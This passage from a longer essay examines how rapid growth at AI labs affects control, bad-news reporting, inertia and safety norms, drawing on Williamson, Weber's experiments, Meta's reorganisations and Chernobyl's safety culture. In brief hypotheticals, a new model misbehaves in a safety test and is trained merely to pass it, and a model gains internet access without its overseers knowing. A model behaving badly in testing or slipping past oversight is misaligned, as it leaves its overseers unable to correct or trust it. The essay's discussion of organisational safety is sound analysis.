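Evidence about what users saw is harder to tie to staffing. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, estimated that weekly English-language posts containing hate speech were about 50% higher after the purchase, while overall activity rose by only 8%. But the increase in hate speech began just before Musk took over, and they said they couldn't attribute it to any particular policy.

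Twitter's purpose had changed too. Musk had promised fewer restrictions on what people could post. A moderator who removed posts that the old management banned but Musk wanted to allow was useful in September 2022 and no longer needed in November, even though the work was the same. Calling that job bloat hides the fact that it became unnecessary because the owner changed the company's purpose.

### A reviewer who finds nothing

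Suppose a frontier lab pays someone to check every software release for dangerous faults, and the reviewer finds none in a year of 100 releases. A manager looking for savings will quickly spot the job as a possible cut.

The clean record is weak evidence that the reviewer is unnecessary. If 1% of releases contained a dangerous fault, a perfect reviewer would still have about a 37% chance of finding nothing in 100 releases. For rarer and worse faults, a single clean year is almost no evidence. If the reviewer costs $300,000 a year and would catch half of all dangerous faults, and a missed fault would cost $1 billion, the post pays for itself when the chance of such a fault is more than about 1 in 1,700 a year. At that rate, the reviewer could find nothing in an entire career and still be worth the money.

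The same arithmetic would justify keeping almost anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster. The lab needs to test whether the reviewer would catch a fault, which it can do by planting some. If the reviewer catches most of the planted faults and has the authority to stop a release, the post is slack and the lab should keep it. The post may also prevent faults, since engineers tend to be more careful when they know that somebody will check.

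A reviewer who misses the planted faults is worse than bloat, because colleagues may be taking risks they think the review will catch. The lab still needs a review, so it should improve this one rather than abolish it. If the reviewer finds the faults but managers release the software anyway, more reviewers won't help. A second reviewer who runs the same tests on the same software will add little, but one who uses different methods may catch what the first missed. High-reliability organisations deliberately keep some duplication for this reason.

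## Loss of control over direction

A frontier lab may carry on as before even after a reviewer finds a dangerous fault. Suppose a new model misbehaves in a safety test two weeks before its launch. The chief executive may never hear of it, because every manager who passes the news up makes it sound a little less serious. If the news arrives, the chief executive may order a delay until somebody understands the cause, but the engineers may think they only have to delay until the model passes the test, and so train it to pass. Or everyone may understand the order and the launch may still go ahead, because the sales team has signed contracts for that date and another team has already taken over the computers that ran the old model.

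These failures need different remedies. A clearer memo won't help a chief executive who has never heard about the test, and better reporting won't release the company from its contracts. A deliberate decision by leaders to relax a safety commitment is not a loss of control.

### Williamson's model

Control loss is the share of a leader's intention that disappears or changes on its way down through the management layers. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used it to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He defined control, usually written α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. If α is 0.9, a manager's direct reports do 90% of what the manager wanted, and the people below them do 90% of that, or 81% of the original.

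In an organisation with n levels, including the chief executive and the most junior staff, an intention passes from one level to the next n − 1 times. The fraction that reaches the bottom is therefore α^(n−1). The table shows the results when every manager has seven direct reports.

| Levels | People | Reaches the bottom if α = 0.95 | If α = 0.9 | If α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
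| 4 | 400 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 2,801 | 81% | 66% | 41% |
| 6 | 19,608 | 77% | 59% | 33% |

Control falls slowly as an organisation grows, because each new level makes room for about seven times as many people. With α at 0.9, Anthropic's growth from about 2,300 people to 5,300 would have added one level and reduced the fraction from 66% to 59%.

A fall in α does much more damage. If a company stays at five levels but α drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the fraction reaching the bottom falls from 66% to 41%. Rapid hiring could plausibly cause such a drop, because a manager and an engineer who both joined recently have had little time to learn what the other means by "urgent" or "finished". However, the model has no term for the speed of growth, and 0.9 is only an illustrative value.

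Williamson's next step was to ask when another level stops being worth its cost. Let m be the value of what a perfectly directed worker would produce, after materials, as a multiple of that worker's wage. Let s be the span of control and β the ratio of a manager's pay to the pay of the people one level down. Measured in workers' wages, the firm's profit is then approximately

s^(n−1) × (m × α^(n−1) − s/(s − β)).

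The term outside the brackets is the number of workers at the bottom level. Inside the brackets, each worker's effective output falls with every added level, while the wage bill per worker, including a share of the managers' pay, stays the same. With m = 2, s = 7, β = 1.3 and α = 0.9, profit is about 79 times a worker's wage at four levels and about 202 times at five, but a sixth level leads to a loss. The most profitable size is therefore five levels, or 2,801 people.

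If α is 0.95 instead, the best number of levels is ten, and the firm would employ about 47 million people. Canbäck noted in a 2002 doctoral thesis that no American business then had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. Williamson's model is compatible with that, but it would be compatible with almost any limit, because its result depends so heavily on the second decimal place of α.

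### Where the assumptions fail

Williamson's evidence for control loss came from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or picture along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. In one, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it. Participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) cites a later review in which virtually every such experiment confirmed the pattern. But an instruction passed down through an organisation with six levels is handed on only five times, and an engineer who finds it odd can ask what it was for.

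Under the model's assumptions, nobody further down corrects a message that a manager has garbled. Two of Williamson's critics, Marris and Mueller, argued that firms with good monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn rejected this because no copy can be more faithful than its original. They are right about copies, but staff can often see the original, because a chief executive can write directly to all 5,300 employees and the message reaches them unchanged.

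This works for a few important messages. It can't replace managers, because people also need to ask how the message applies to their own work. Ten minutes a year with each of 5,300 employees would take a chief executive about 22 working weeks.

Williamson also assumed that every manager has the same span. In the cost model of *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, which balances managers' wages against the cost of slow decisions, the best spans get wider towards the bottom of the hierarchy. A narrower span adds levels, but the extra attention from managers should raise α. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten reports and four if each has five. If α is 0.9 with ten reports, it must rise above about 0.93 with five for more of the leader's intention to reach the workers.

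Part of the loss may come from staff who understand an instruction but don't bother to follow it. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) argued that this need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when they are being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say a later paper refuted the mathematics behind this argument. Surprise checks would in any case do little about honest misunderstanding, since an engineer who has misunderstood an order will follow the mistaken version whether or not anyone is watching.

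### Bad news on the way up

Leaders lose information as well as influence. Williamson pointed out that a fully occupied chief executive can learn about a new division only by knowing less about the old ones, and that information now passes through an extra level of management. He cited the economist Kenneth Boulding's warning that the heads of large, authoritarian organisations may end up "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

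Even with honest staff, one gap in a leader's knowledge can lead to another. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's model, a superior decides what to ask based on what she already knows. If she doesn't know that an AI model has gained access to the internet, for example, she won't ask whether the safety tests cover it. Her staff answer the questions she did ask, so she still doesn't learn about the access, and her next questions miss it too.

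They simulated this ten times, for 100 rounds each, and control collapsed suddenly in eight of the runs. In longer runs, it eventually collapsed in the other two as well. They concluded that every organisation becomes uncontrollable in the end. But in an earlier version, where the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, control did not collapse. It collapsed only after they made poor questions do disproportionate damage, a change they based on experiments showing that people distort material more when it makes little sense to them. The simulation shows how a collapse could happen, but provides very little evidence of how often one does.

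Staff also have reasons to hide bad news. Raymond Arnold explains why in *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (2023), an essay on the dangers of scaling up organisations. In a company with only a chief executive and some people making widgets, the chief executive sees whether the company makes money, and the others see whether the widgets work. With three layers of managers in between, the middle layer never speaks to anyone who deals directly with either. Its superiors can't easily tell who is doing well, so they rely on signs of progress that look good in a report.

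Managers who care most about promotion learn to produce these signs. They get promoted and then decide who else does. In Arnold's account, later recruits assume this behaviour is the job. One generation of managers picks work because it looks valuable, the next pretends to do such work, and after that hardly anyone notices the pretence. These distortions don't cancel out as random mistakes might, because nearly everyone pushes in the same direction. Anthropic and OpenAI are both big enough to have the three layers he was worried about, even with ten direct reports per manager.

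Arnold supports this with five anecdotes. In one, a manager at a company of about 500 people misreported his team's numbers. An employee who met regularly with the manager's boss waited months to mention it because an accusation could have made her life much worse, and the boss was then too busy to act. In another, Arnold was building a tool at Spotify to give new employees the right software permissions when he discovered another office was building something similar. He found himself inventing reasons why his own project should survive. Both projects continued for about another year, and neither quite worked.

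There is little systematic evidence. Arnold called his own arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy" and invited readers to say what data would persuade them. He drew on a series of essays by Zvi Mowshowitz, which in turn drew on *Moral Mazes*, a book by the sociologist Robert Jackall about managers in a few large American companies. Case studies like Jackall's can show that this behaviour exists and how it makes sense to the people involved, but not how common it is or whether a company with five layers has more of it than a company with three. A reader of *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* with over ten years in middle management, in organisations of more than 1,000 people, had seen many such incidents but still thought the essay undervalued middle managers.

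### Structural inertia

A well-informed leader whose orders are passed down accurately may still be unable to change the organisation's direction. The best-known explanation is structural inertia, a theory that the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman developed in 1977 and 1984. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) outline the theory, which starts from the premise that outsiders want an organisation to work reliably and to account for how it did the work. A health-care provider, for instance, needs to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment.

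To be reliable and accountable, an organisation has to work in much the same way from month to month, so it writes down its goals and standardises its routines. Organisations that do this are more likely to survive, but their routines become hard to change, and more so as they get older and larger. The theory predicts that old, large organisations seldom try to change their core features, and that trying makes an organisation more likely to fail. One reason is that a change in one department tends to force changes in others, and the organisation works badly until all of them have adapted.

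Hannan and Freeman treat inertia as relative to how fast an organisation's surroundings change. A cement company that takes three years to reorganise may be quick enough for its market, while an AI company that takes one year may be too late. The frontier labs are young, which should make them flexible, but their size is making them less so.

Inertia both harms and helps safety. It makes it hard to stop a launch that hundreds of people have been preparing for, but also hard for a manager in a hurry to drop a test that the company has run before every previous launch. A company that removes its routines to move faster also loses this protection.

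### The case for managers and delegation

Williamson's model treats every departure from the leader's intention as a loss, which assumes the leader is right, but often somebody further down knows better. An engineer who sees a customer's account sending thousands of suspicious requests will usually make a better decision about blocking it than an executive who reads a summary the next day. Delegating the decision also means less information has to pass through the layers of management. Delegation works less well when the person deciding doesn't bear the consequences, as when a product team accepts a risk on behalf of the whole company.

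When a company removes a layer of managers, somebody still has to do their work. A company of 2,801 people where each manager has seven direct reports has 343 front-line managers. If it abolishes that layer, the 49 managers above it have 49 direct reports each, and even one who did nothing else could spend only about 49 minutes a week on each person. Bad news would pass through fewer people, but managers might never have time to hear it. The experienced reader of Arnold's essay added that senior managers who step in to do a middle manager's job often rely on an outdated idea of the work from when they did it themselves.

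Doing without bosses doesn't solve the problem either. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider a law partnership in which nobody gives orders. The partners still need to know who has expertise in what and who has time to help. When there are too many partners to keep track of, they appoint somebody to collect and pass on this information, and that person will sometimes get it wrong.

### Meta's AI division

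Meta shows that a very large company can change course. Its Llama models had gained a big following, but Llama 4 had a lukewarm reception in April 2025. Zuckerberg rang Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, and two days later Wang sent him a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang's first principle was that Meta didn't need many people as long as they were very good, and his second was to be willing to start from scratch. That June, after several senior staff had left, Meta moved its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang joined to lead.

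In October 2025 the unit cut about 600 of its several thousand jobs. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that Meta thought its older AI groups had become too bureaucratic. Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". The cuts affected the long-standing research group, product work and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, a new group that was still hiring. Meta expected most of those affected to find other jobs within the company.

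Wang's reason has more to do with the difficulty of coordinating people, the problem behind Brooks's law, than with loss of control. If the unit had 3,000 people, losing 600 would reduce the number of possible pairs of people by 36%, but it might not remove a single level of management. Setting up a small, separate group probably did more for control, because decisions pass through fewer levels in a new group than in an old one with several layers.

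The first results came about ten months after the reorganisation. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which it called "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts" (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). A Meta executive conceded to Axios that the model was not a new state of the art, though it was competitive at some tasks (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). Meta also acknowledged a gap in coding. An updated version in July still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models on one coding leaderboard (Fortune, 2026).

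Muse Wonder followed in October. It was the new unit's first model that Meta called frontier-class. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 44 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but the firm had not scored the stronger "Full" version of Muse Wonder.

Meta has clearly recovered from Llama 4, but it is hard to say how much the new structure contributed. The company also hired expensive researchers from its rivals, and Witman put its expected 2026 capital spending at $130 billion to $145 billion, nearly double the previous year's. Meta might also have improved under the old structure if it had spent that much.

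The rebuilt unit has had trouble keeping people. Andrew Tulloch, a prominent 2025 recruit, was leaving by September 2026 and had delayed his departure until Muse was out, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). In October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that, after about three months, Meta had also parted with the specialists it had hired from an AI safety start-up. Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said its safety work would continue, according to Jeon (2026) of the South Korean outlet iNews24.

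A second, company-wide reorganisation went worse. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) used internal documents to reconstruct Project OT, a plan that Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised in January 2026. AI agents would take over much of the daily work, and the executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60%, with layoffs in May and November. The night before the first round, Zuckerberg changed his mind. Meta still laid off 10% of its employees the next day but stopped planning the November round. By then the staff were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents weren't delivering the expected productivity gains. Klaric (2026), in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, described a company left with low morale and a mercenary culture.

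Project OT failed because its leaders were wrong about what the agents could do, not because managers garbled the instruction. Employees understood it well enough to rebel, and a more obedient company might have carried out the larger cuts before anyone corrected the leaders. Meta could change direction twice in five months because its founder could order it to, and that kind of control would score highly in Williamson's model.

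### Turnover at xAI

Leaders can also rebuild a group too often. In *RSI's human factors*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks Meta was right to tear down its Llama organisation, which had a reputation for political infighting. But he believes that one too many rounds of turnover "without a plan" stifled xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models.

This is one commentator's opinion, and he gives no figures for how many people left xAI or when. People also readily credit a company with a plan once its models have improved. The mechanism is still plausible. Meta's new unit needed about ten months to release its first model, so a company that replaced its researchers every year would get little from each group before the next one arrived. Few people would remain to tell the newcomers what the last group had tried.

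Losing famous people is less serious if the organisation can work without them. Lambert recalls that many observers, including himself for a time, thought Google was finished as a leading developer after Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and other key employees left. They knew Google still had the talent and money to build a competitive model but didn't factor that into their forecasts. He now argues that the organisation can matter more than its best individuals.

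## Dilution of norms

Norm dilution is the weakening of shared practices as people who never learned them become a larger share of the staff. An organisation can hire so fast that the people who know its practices become a minority, even if nobody leaves. The number of newcomers is easy to calculate, but it is harder to tell whether they weaken the practices, since most newcomers learn them.

### The share of newcomers

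Take an organisation with H employees at the start of the year and a growth factor of g, and let a be the share of those employees who leave during the year. At the end of the year it has gH employees, of whom (1 − a)H were there at the start. The share with less than a year's service is therefore

1 − (1 − a)/g.

If a company of 1,000 people triples in a year and a tenth of the original staff leave, 900 of its 3,000 people have been there for at least a year and the other 70% are new. Recruits who leave during the year don't change that percentage, because their replacements are also new.

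OpenAI came close to this example. Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer, joined in May 2024, when the company had a little over 1,000 people. He recalled in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that a year later it had over 3,000 and he was in the top 30% by length of service. These figures are too rough to establish so close a match. If the company actually grew by a factor of 2.8, the same 30% would mean that 16% of the staff had left. His account also suggests that OpenAI grew less evenly than its published headcounts imply, tripling in one year and then growing by only about half in the next ten months.

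| Growth factor | Newcomers if nobody leaves | If 10% leave | If 20% leave | If 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% | 73% | 77% |

An organisation of constant size can reduce its share of newcomers only by keeping people longer. Keeping people barely helps a company that triples, because two thirds of its staff would be new even if nobody left. A rough estimate of the leaving rate is therefore good enough. *#2 AI Labs*, an online post about the market for AI staff, puts the share of recruits who stay two years at 80% for Anthropic and 67% for OpenAI, which means about 11% and 18% leave each year. The post is a weak source, but a company that tripled in a year would have 70% newcomers at the lower rate and 73% at the higher one.

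Newcomers may also be unevenly spread across teams. If a company assigned 3,000 people at random to 375 teams of eight, and 70% of them had joined within the past year, about 22 teams would consist entirely of newcomers. If half were new, only one or two teams would. A company can avoid this by putting experienced people on every team, but their current managers may not want to give them up.

### Median tenure

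Half the staff have been in an organisation for longer than the median tenure and half for less. If nobody leaves, the people who were there when it was half its present size now make up exactly half of it. The median tenure is therefore the time the organisation took to double. Under steady growth that is

12 × ln 2 / ln g months,

which gives more than seven years at a growth factor of 1.1, 12 months at a factor of 2 and about seven and a half months at 3. If people leave, and are equally likely to do so whatever their length of service, g/(1 − a) takes the place of g and the median gets shorter.

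The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median tenure at Anthropic was roughly nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) described this as his own analysis, based on the company's youth and rapid growth, not a company figure. Published headcounts imply a similar median, since Anthropic had about 5,300 people at the end of September and had passed half that number eight to nine months earlier. This doesn't independently confirm Kedrosky's estimate, because he also reasoned from growth.

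Kedrosky thought that so many recent hires could strain a company that presents itself as mission-driven. He also suggested, without giving figures, that money might divide the staff, since newer employees received their stock at much higher prices than earlier ones did.

When an organisation grows at a steady rate, its median tenure and share of newcomers stay the same from year to year. If it triples in size every year, two thirds of its staff at the end of each year joined during that year. But the share of original staff keeps shrinking, and after five years it is at most one in 243.

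### A simulation of how norms pass on

French-Owen noticed that people's views of OpenAI varied with how long they had worked there. He thought the longest-serving were the most likely to see it as a research lab or a non-profit working for good. Norm dilution would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. The maker of ChatGPT attracts different applicants than a little-known research lab does. The company had also changed, so the newcomers may have been describing it accurately, in which case slower hiring would not have preserved the older view.

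*Keeping the Faith* (J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, 1991) presents a computer simulation of how norms pass to newcomers. Each simulated employee has an enculturation score, which measures how fully they share the norms managers want. In every period the organisation hires from a pool of applicants, its members influence one another, and some leave. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006), describing a later use of the model, listed its main settings as the firm's growth rate, hiring selectivity, the type and extent of socialisation, and turnover rate.

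In the original version of the update rule, managers pull each employee's score towards their ideal, while colleagues pull it towards their own average. In *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, Carroll and Harrison later gave every pair of employees a separate tie whose strength changes with their similarity. If similar people influence each other more, a large group of recruits from the same rival firm might listen mainly to one another.

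A much simpler calculation, using only averages, shows why it matters whom people learn from. It starts with a company where everyone asks a colleague to check their work before release, and assumes that only 40% of recruits arrive with this habit. If people learn only from their colleagues, the careful and the careless become more alike, but the average doesn't change. If newcomers make up 70% of staff each year, the average falls from 100% to 58% after one year, 45% after two and 42% after three. If they make up 10%, it is still 84% after three years, but it too will eventually fall to 40%.

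If managers also use training and example to close half of the remaining gap between actual behaviour and the ideal each year, the average stops falling.

| How people learn | 10% newcomers a year | 70% newcomers a year |
|---|---|---|
| From colleagues only, after three years | 84% | 42% |
| From colleagues only, in the long run | 40% | 40% |
| From managers as well, in the long run | 95% | 75% |

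Fast growth lowers the level at which the norm settles, but the norm does not keep declining. Harrison and Carroll similarly concluded that, contrary to the usual expectation, a culture could remain stable through rapid growth and high turnover. But a stable culture can still be too weak. In the example, a quarter of the work would go out unchecked every year.

High turnover can strengthen a norm if the people who leave never accepted it. Suppose 80 people in a company of 100 follow a practice, ten people leave, and six of their ten replacements follow it. If all ten who left had ignored the practice, 86 people now follow it. If they were representative of the staff, only 78 do. Growth may also help if people are most open to influence when they are new, because a fast-growing company has a larger share of new people.

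There is some evidence that people who fit in badly do leave. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (*Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment*, 2016) used employees' language to measure how they adapted to their firm's culture, and found that those who adapted quickly at first were less likely to lose their jobs involuntarily. But a recruit who keeps objecting to a careless habit also fits in badly, so the same process can remove the people who would have corrected a bad norm.

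Growth can still do harm in Carroll and Harrison's model. In their simulations of mergers, growth slowed the integration of the two firms' cultures and shrinkage sped it up. One likely reason is that a growing firm keeps adding people who know neither culture. In other simulations, a wide spread of tenures usually went with a wide spread of enculturation, but the strength of the link depended heavily on circumstances.

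All these results depend on settings the modellers choose. *Shape up or ship out* (Kitts and Trowbridge, 2007) re-examined a model of this kind to see how robust its published conclusions were and when they applied. The most important unknown for a real company is how much of the gap its training closes in a year, which was an assumption in the example above. If managers have less time for each recruit when hiring speeds up, training will weaken just as the share of newcomers rises, and the norm will settle lower than in the table.

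### Growing a group in the laboratory

The economist Roberto Weber studied the same problem with people instead of simulated employees. In the game that Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), used, each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, described as the time they contribute to a joint report. A player's payoff in dollars for each round is

0.20 + 0.20 × (the lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (the player's own number).

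If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $0.90. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.30. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30. Nobody can profit by slacking when the others work hard, since a player who chooses 6 when everyone else chooses 7 earns $0.10 less. The only good reason to choose a low number is the fear that another player will choose one.

That fear grows with the size of the group. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only if there is more than a 50% chance that all of them choose 7. The player therefore needs to be just over 50% confident that a single partner will choose 7, but about 94% confident in each of 11 others.

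Earlier experiments that Weber collected show the same pattern. By the fifth round, 86% of 37 pairs had settled on 7, compared with 18% of 27 groups of three. In all 14 groups of eight or more, at least one player was choosing 1. Weber's five control groups, each with 12 players from the start, also ended at 1.

He then tried growing the groups. Twelve sessions began with two players and ran for 22 rounds, with new players joining, almost always one at a time, until there were 12 players. Players couldn't discuss their choices, and everyone knew when new players would join. In nine sessions, the players waiting to join saw the lowest number from every round, and everyone knew this. In the other three, they waited in a different room and joined without knowing what had happened.

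| How the group reached 12 players | Sessions | Lowest choice in each session, fourth round with 12 players | Players choosing 7 in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at 12 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 5% |
| Grew, newcomers saw the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 | 30% |
| Grew, newcomers did not see it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

Three of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history stayed at 7 as they grew to 12 players, which no large group had managed in earlier experiments. Three others had fallen to 1 by the time they reached 12 players. Every group whose newcomers did not know the history had fallen to 1 by the time it had eight players. In each of those sessions, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 on their first turn, so the fall was not due to a single player.

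The groups that grew with a known history did better than the other two kinds, but there were few sessions, and the differences are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level if each session counts as one observation. Weber ran all three sessions without a known history at Carnegie Mellon, but unusual caution among its students is a doubtful explanation for the results of those sessions, because two of the three groups that stayed at 7 throughout their growth were also from Carnegie Mellon.

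The main experiment is better evidence about the effect of knowing the group's history than about the effect of speed, because Weber never compared fast with slow growth among groups whose newcomers knew the history. He had two other reasons to recommend slow growth. In his mathematical model, a group whose newcomers know the history is likely to keep its choices higher if it grows more slowly. He also ran four sessions in which one participant acted as manager and decided when to add people. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first, and the lowest choice fell. Two of them started again at a slower pace and reached 12 players with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

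Based on those two successes, Weber suggested that managers add people only when a group meets certain conditions, rather than on a fixed timetable. He also noted that people deciding how fast to grow may not immediately see the need to go slowly.

Existing members can cause some of the damage. Across the growth sessions, the lowest choice in the group fell 34 times, 24 of them in rounds when somebody joined. In one session the group seemed to develop a rule that the lowest choice drops by one whenever the group grows, and several players began lowering their choices in advance. If a company's veterans expect standards to slip with each intake, they could cause the same decline, even if the new people were willing to follow the old standard.

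### From twelve players to a company

Weber's players could not talk to each other, or choose, train or dismiss colleagues. Companies can do all of these, so they may be able to absorb newcomers faster than his groups did. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let players leave their groups and let groups merge. Large groups that coordinated well became the norm in most of their experimental communities. These groups seemed to grow from small ones that worked at full effort and did not panic when results dipped, and players who doubted this approach at first eventually changed their minds.

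A company's task is harder in other ways. Everyone in Weber's game wanted the same outcome, and a newcomer could learn everything about the group's past from one number. In a company, an engineer who stops to investigate a strange test result may miss a deadline, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A new colleague who sees only that the product shipped on time may never learn that anyone investigated the result. Written records of past decisions would help, but only if newcomers read them and everyone else trusts that they have.

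The game also best fits work where the least careful person determines the result, such as keeping a password secret. If any one of five reviewers can catch a fault, a careless newcomer does less harm. Rounds of a game can't be converted into months of employment, so the experiment can't show whether doubling in a year is too fast.

### Founders' models of employment

Researchers on the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s, found that a company's early choices often last, which suggests that newcomers don't always wash out old norms. They asked founders whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked chief executives whether they had one now. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) sorts the answers by why employees would stay, how the firm would select them and what would keep their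 work in order. These could combine in 36 ways, but most firms fell into five types.

| Model | Why people stay | How the firm selects them | What keeps work in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Cultural fit | Colleagues |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work and chances to develop | Skills for the job | Formal procedures |
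| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | The boss's supervision |

Baron, Burton and Hannan's *The Road Taken* (1996) examined 100 firms in their first decade and traced how the founders' models shaped later personnel management. The group's further work linked the models to how bureaucratic a firm became and to its chances of going public.

In data on more than 100 firms from 1991 to 1995, Baron and colleagues found that changing the model increased staff turnover, which harmed revenue growth. The extra departures seemed to be concentrated among the most senior employees. For a growing firm, that means losing the people best able to teach newcomers when it has already told everyone that the old way no longer applies.

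Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argued in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* that changing a young firm's employment model destabilises it more than replacing its founder with an outside chief executive. *When (Organizational) Change Hurts*, a summary of work by Hsu, Baron and colleagues, reports that firms that changed the founder's model were three times as likely to fail as those that kept it.

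The threefold difference probably exaggerates the effect of the change. Michael Hannan told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms sometimes tightened their controls under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short, and that such changes were often meant to cut costs. A firm in that position is already more likely to fail. The evidence that founders' models persist also has weaknesses. The typical firm was six years old when the researchers first visited, so later events may have altered how founders remembered their plans. When an answer was unclear, the researchers put the firm in the engineering category, which may have hidden some changes.

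Hannan also argued that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better in larger firms, but that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. A fast-growing firm has to choose sooner. It can keep a model that relies on colleagues knowing each other, even though most have only just met, or it can introduce formal procedures and risk losing experienced staff.

These studies don't measure dilution directly. They cover models of employment rather than particular habits, such as checking a colleague's work, and they record only changes that leaders chose. A firm could keep hiring for cultural fit for ten years while its recruits gradually became less careful.

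### Newcomers with better norms

Dilution weakens bad practices as readily as good ones. If the 20 founding employees of a start-up all share one password, and the next 40 come from a bank where that would be a sacking offence, losing the founders' norm is an improvement. In the earlier calculation, growth lowered the average only because recruits had worse habits than existing staff. If 90% of recruits ask for checks and only 70% of existing staff do, tripling the company raises the average to 83% before any training.

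Newcomers may also help where a shared culture makes an organisation slower to change. In Carrillo and Gromb's theoretical model, presented in *Cultural Inertia and Uniformity in Organizations*, old and culturally uniform organisations are reluctant to adopt a new culture when their surroundings change. French-Owen thought OpenAI benefited from hiring senior leaders from outside, which he called "infusing new external DNA". Newcomers may also react to risks that existing staff overlook. For example, someone from an airline may be alarmed by a shortcut that everybody else stopped noticing years ago.

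Recruits bring habits from their previous employers, and these may not be the habits the company needs. French-Owen described a large flow of engineers from Meta to OpenAI, and thought OpenAI resembled early Meta in its desire to move quickly. Experience at Meta may help engineers run a popular app, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be careful with dangerous models. A lab that wants new hires to improve its safety norms has to select for that when recruiting.

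Carrillo and Gromb also found an advantage in uniformity. When people expect a culture to last, they have more reason to learn skills that are useful only within it. Forty recruits from one bank can bring a working practice with them, but forty from different companies may weaken the organisation's existing practice without agreeing on a new one. For example, some engineers come from firms where the author of a change must test it, and others from firms where the reviewer must. Either rule is safe if everyone follows it. But if the author expects the reviewer to run the test and the reviewer assumes the author already has, nobody tests the change.

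## Safety culture

For a company that handles something dangerous, the norms most worth protecting from dilution are those that make people stop and deal with a safety problem. The term for these norms, "safety culture", comes from a report on the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes safety standards for nuclear power, wrote the report later that year and used the term for what the plant had lacked.

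The term "safety culture" spread before its meaning was settled. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that, as an overriding priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by ...". Under this definition, the amount of caution should depend on the significance of the issue. A lab that puts a font change through the same review as a new model gives the font too much attention and leaves its reviewers less time for the model.

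The Soviet authorities at first blamed Chernobyl's operators almost entirely. In 1992 the IAEA revised its own account and put more weight on the reactor's design. Engineers at another plant had discovered in 1983 that the control rods, which are supposed to slow the reaction, could speed it up as they went in, but nobody corrected the fault. Chernobyl's operators also did not know what had caused a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. The IAEA concluded that safety culture had been deficient among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant. The operators had made serious mistakes, but a Soviet commission, citing psychological studies, described them as no better and no worse than the staff of other nuclear plants.

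### Rules, safety teams and fear

Safety culture is more than following written rules. Soviet regulations already contained many of its requirements, but nobody enforced them. The IAEA considers even good practices inadequate if people carry them out mechanically, so enforcement alone would not have been enough. Suppose an engineer at an AI lab has to run 200 safety tests before a release, and the model passes them all in half the usual time. The rule allows the engineer to approve the release, but a good safety culture would lead them to find out first why the tests ran so fast. The IAEA's *INSAG-15* (2002) treats formal systems as essential and the workforce's commitment as equally important.

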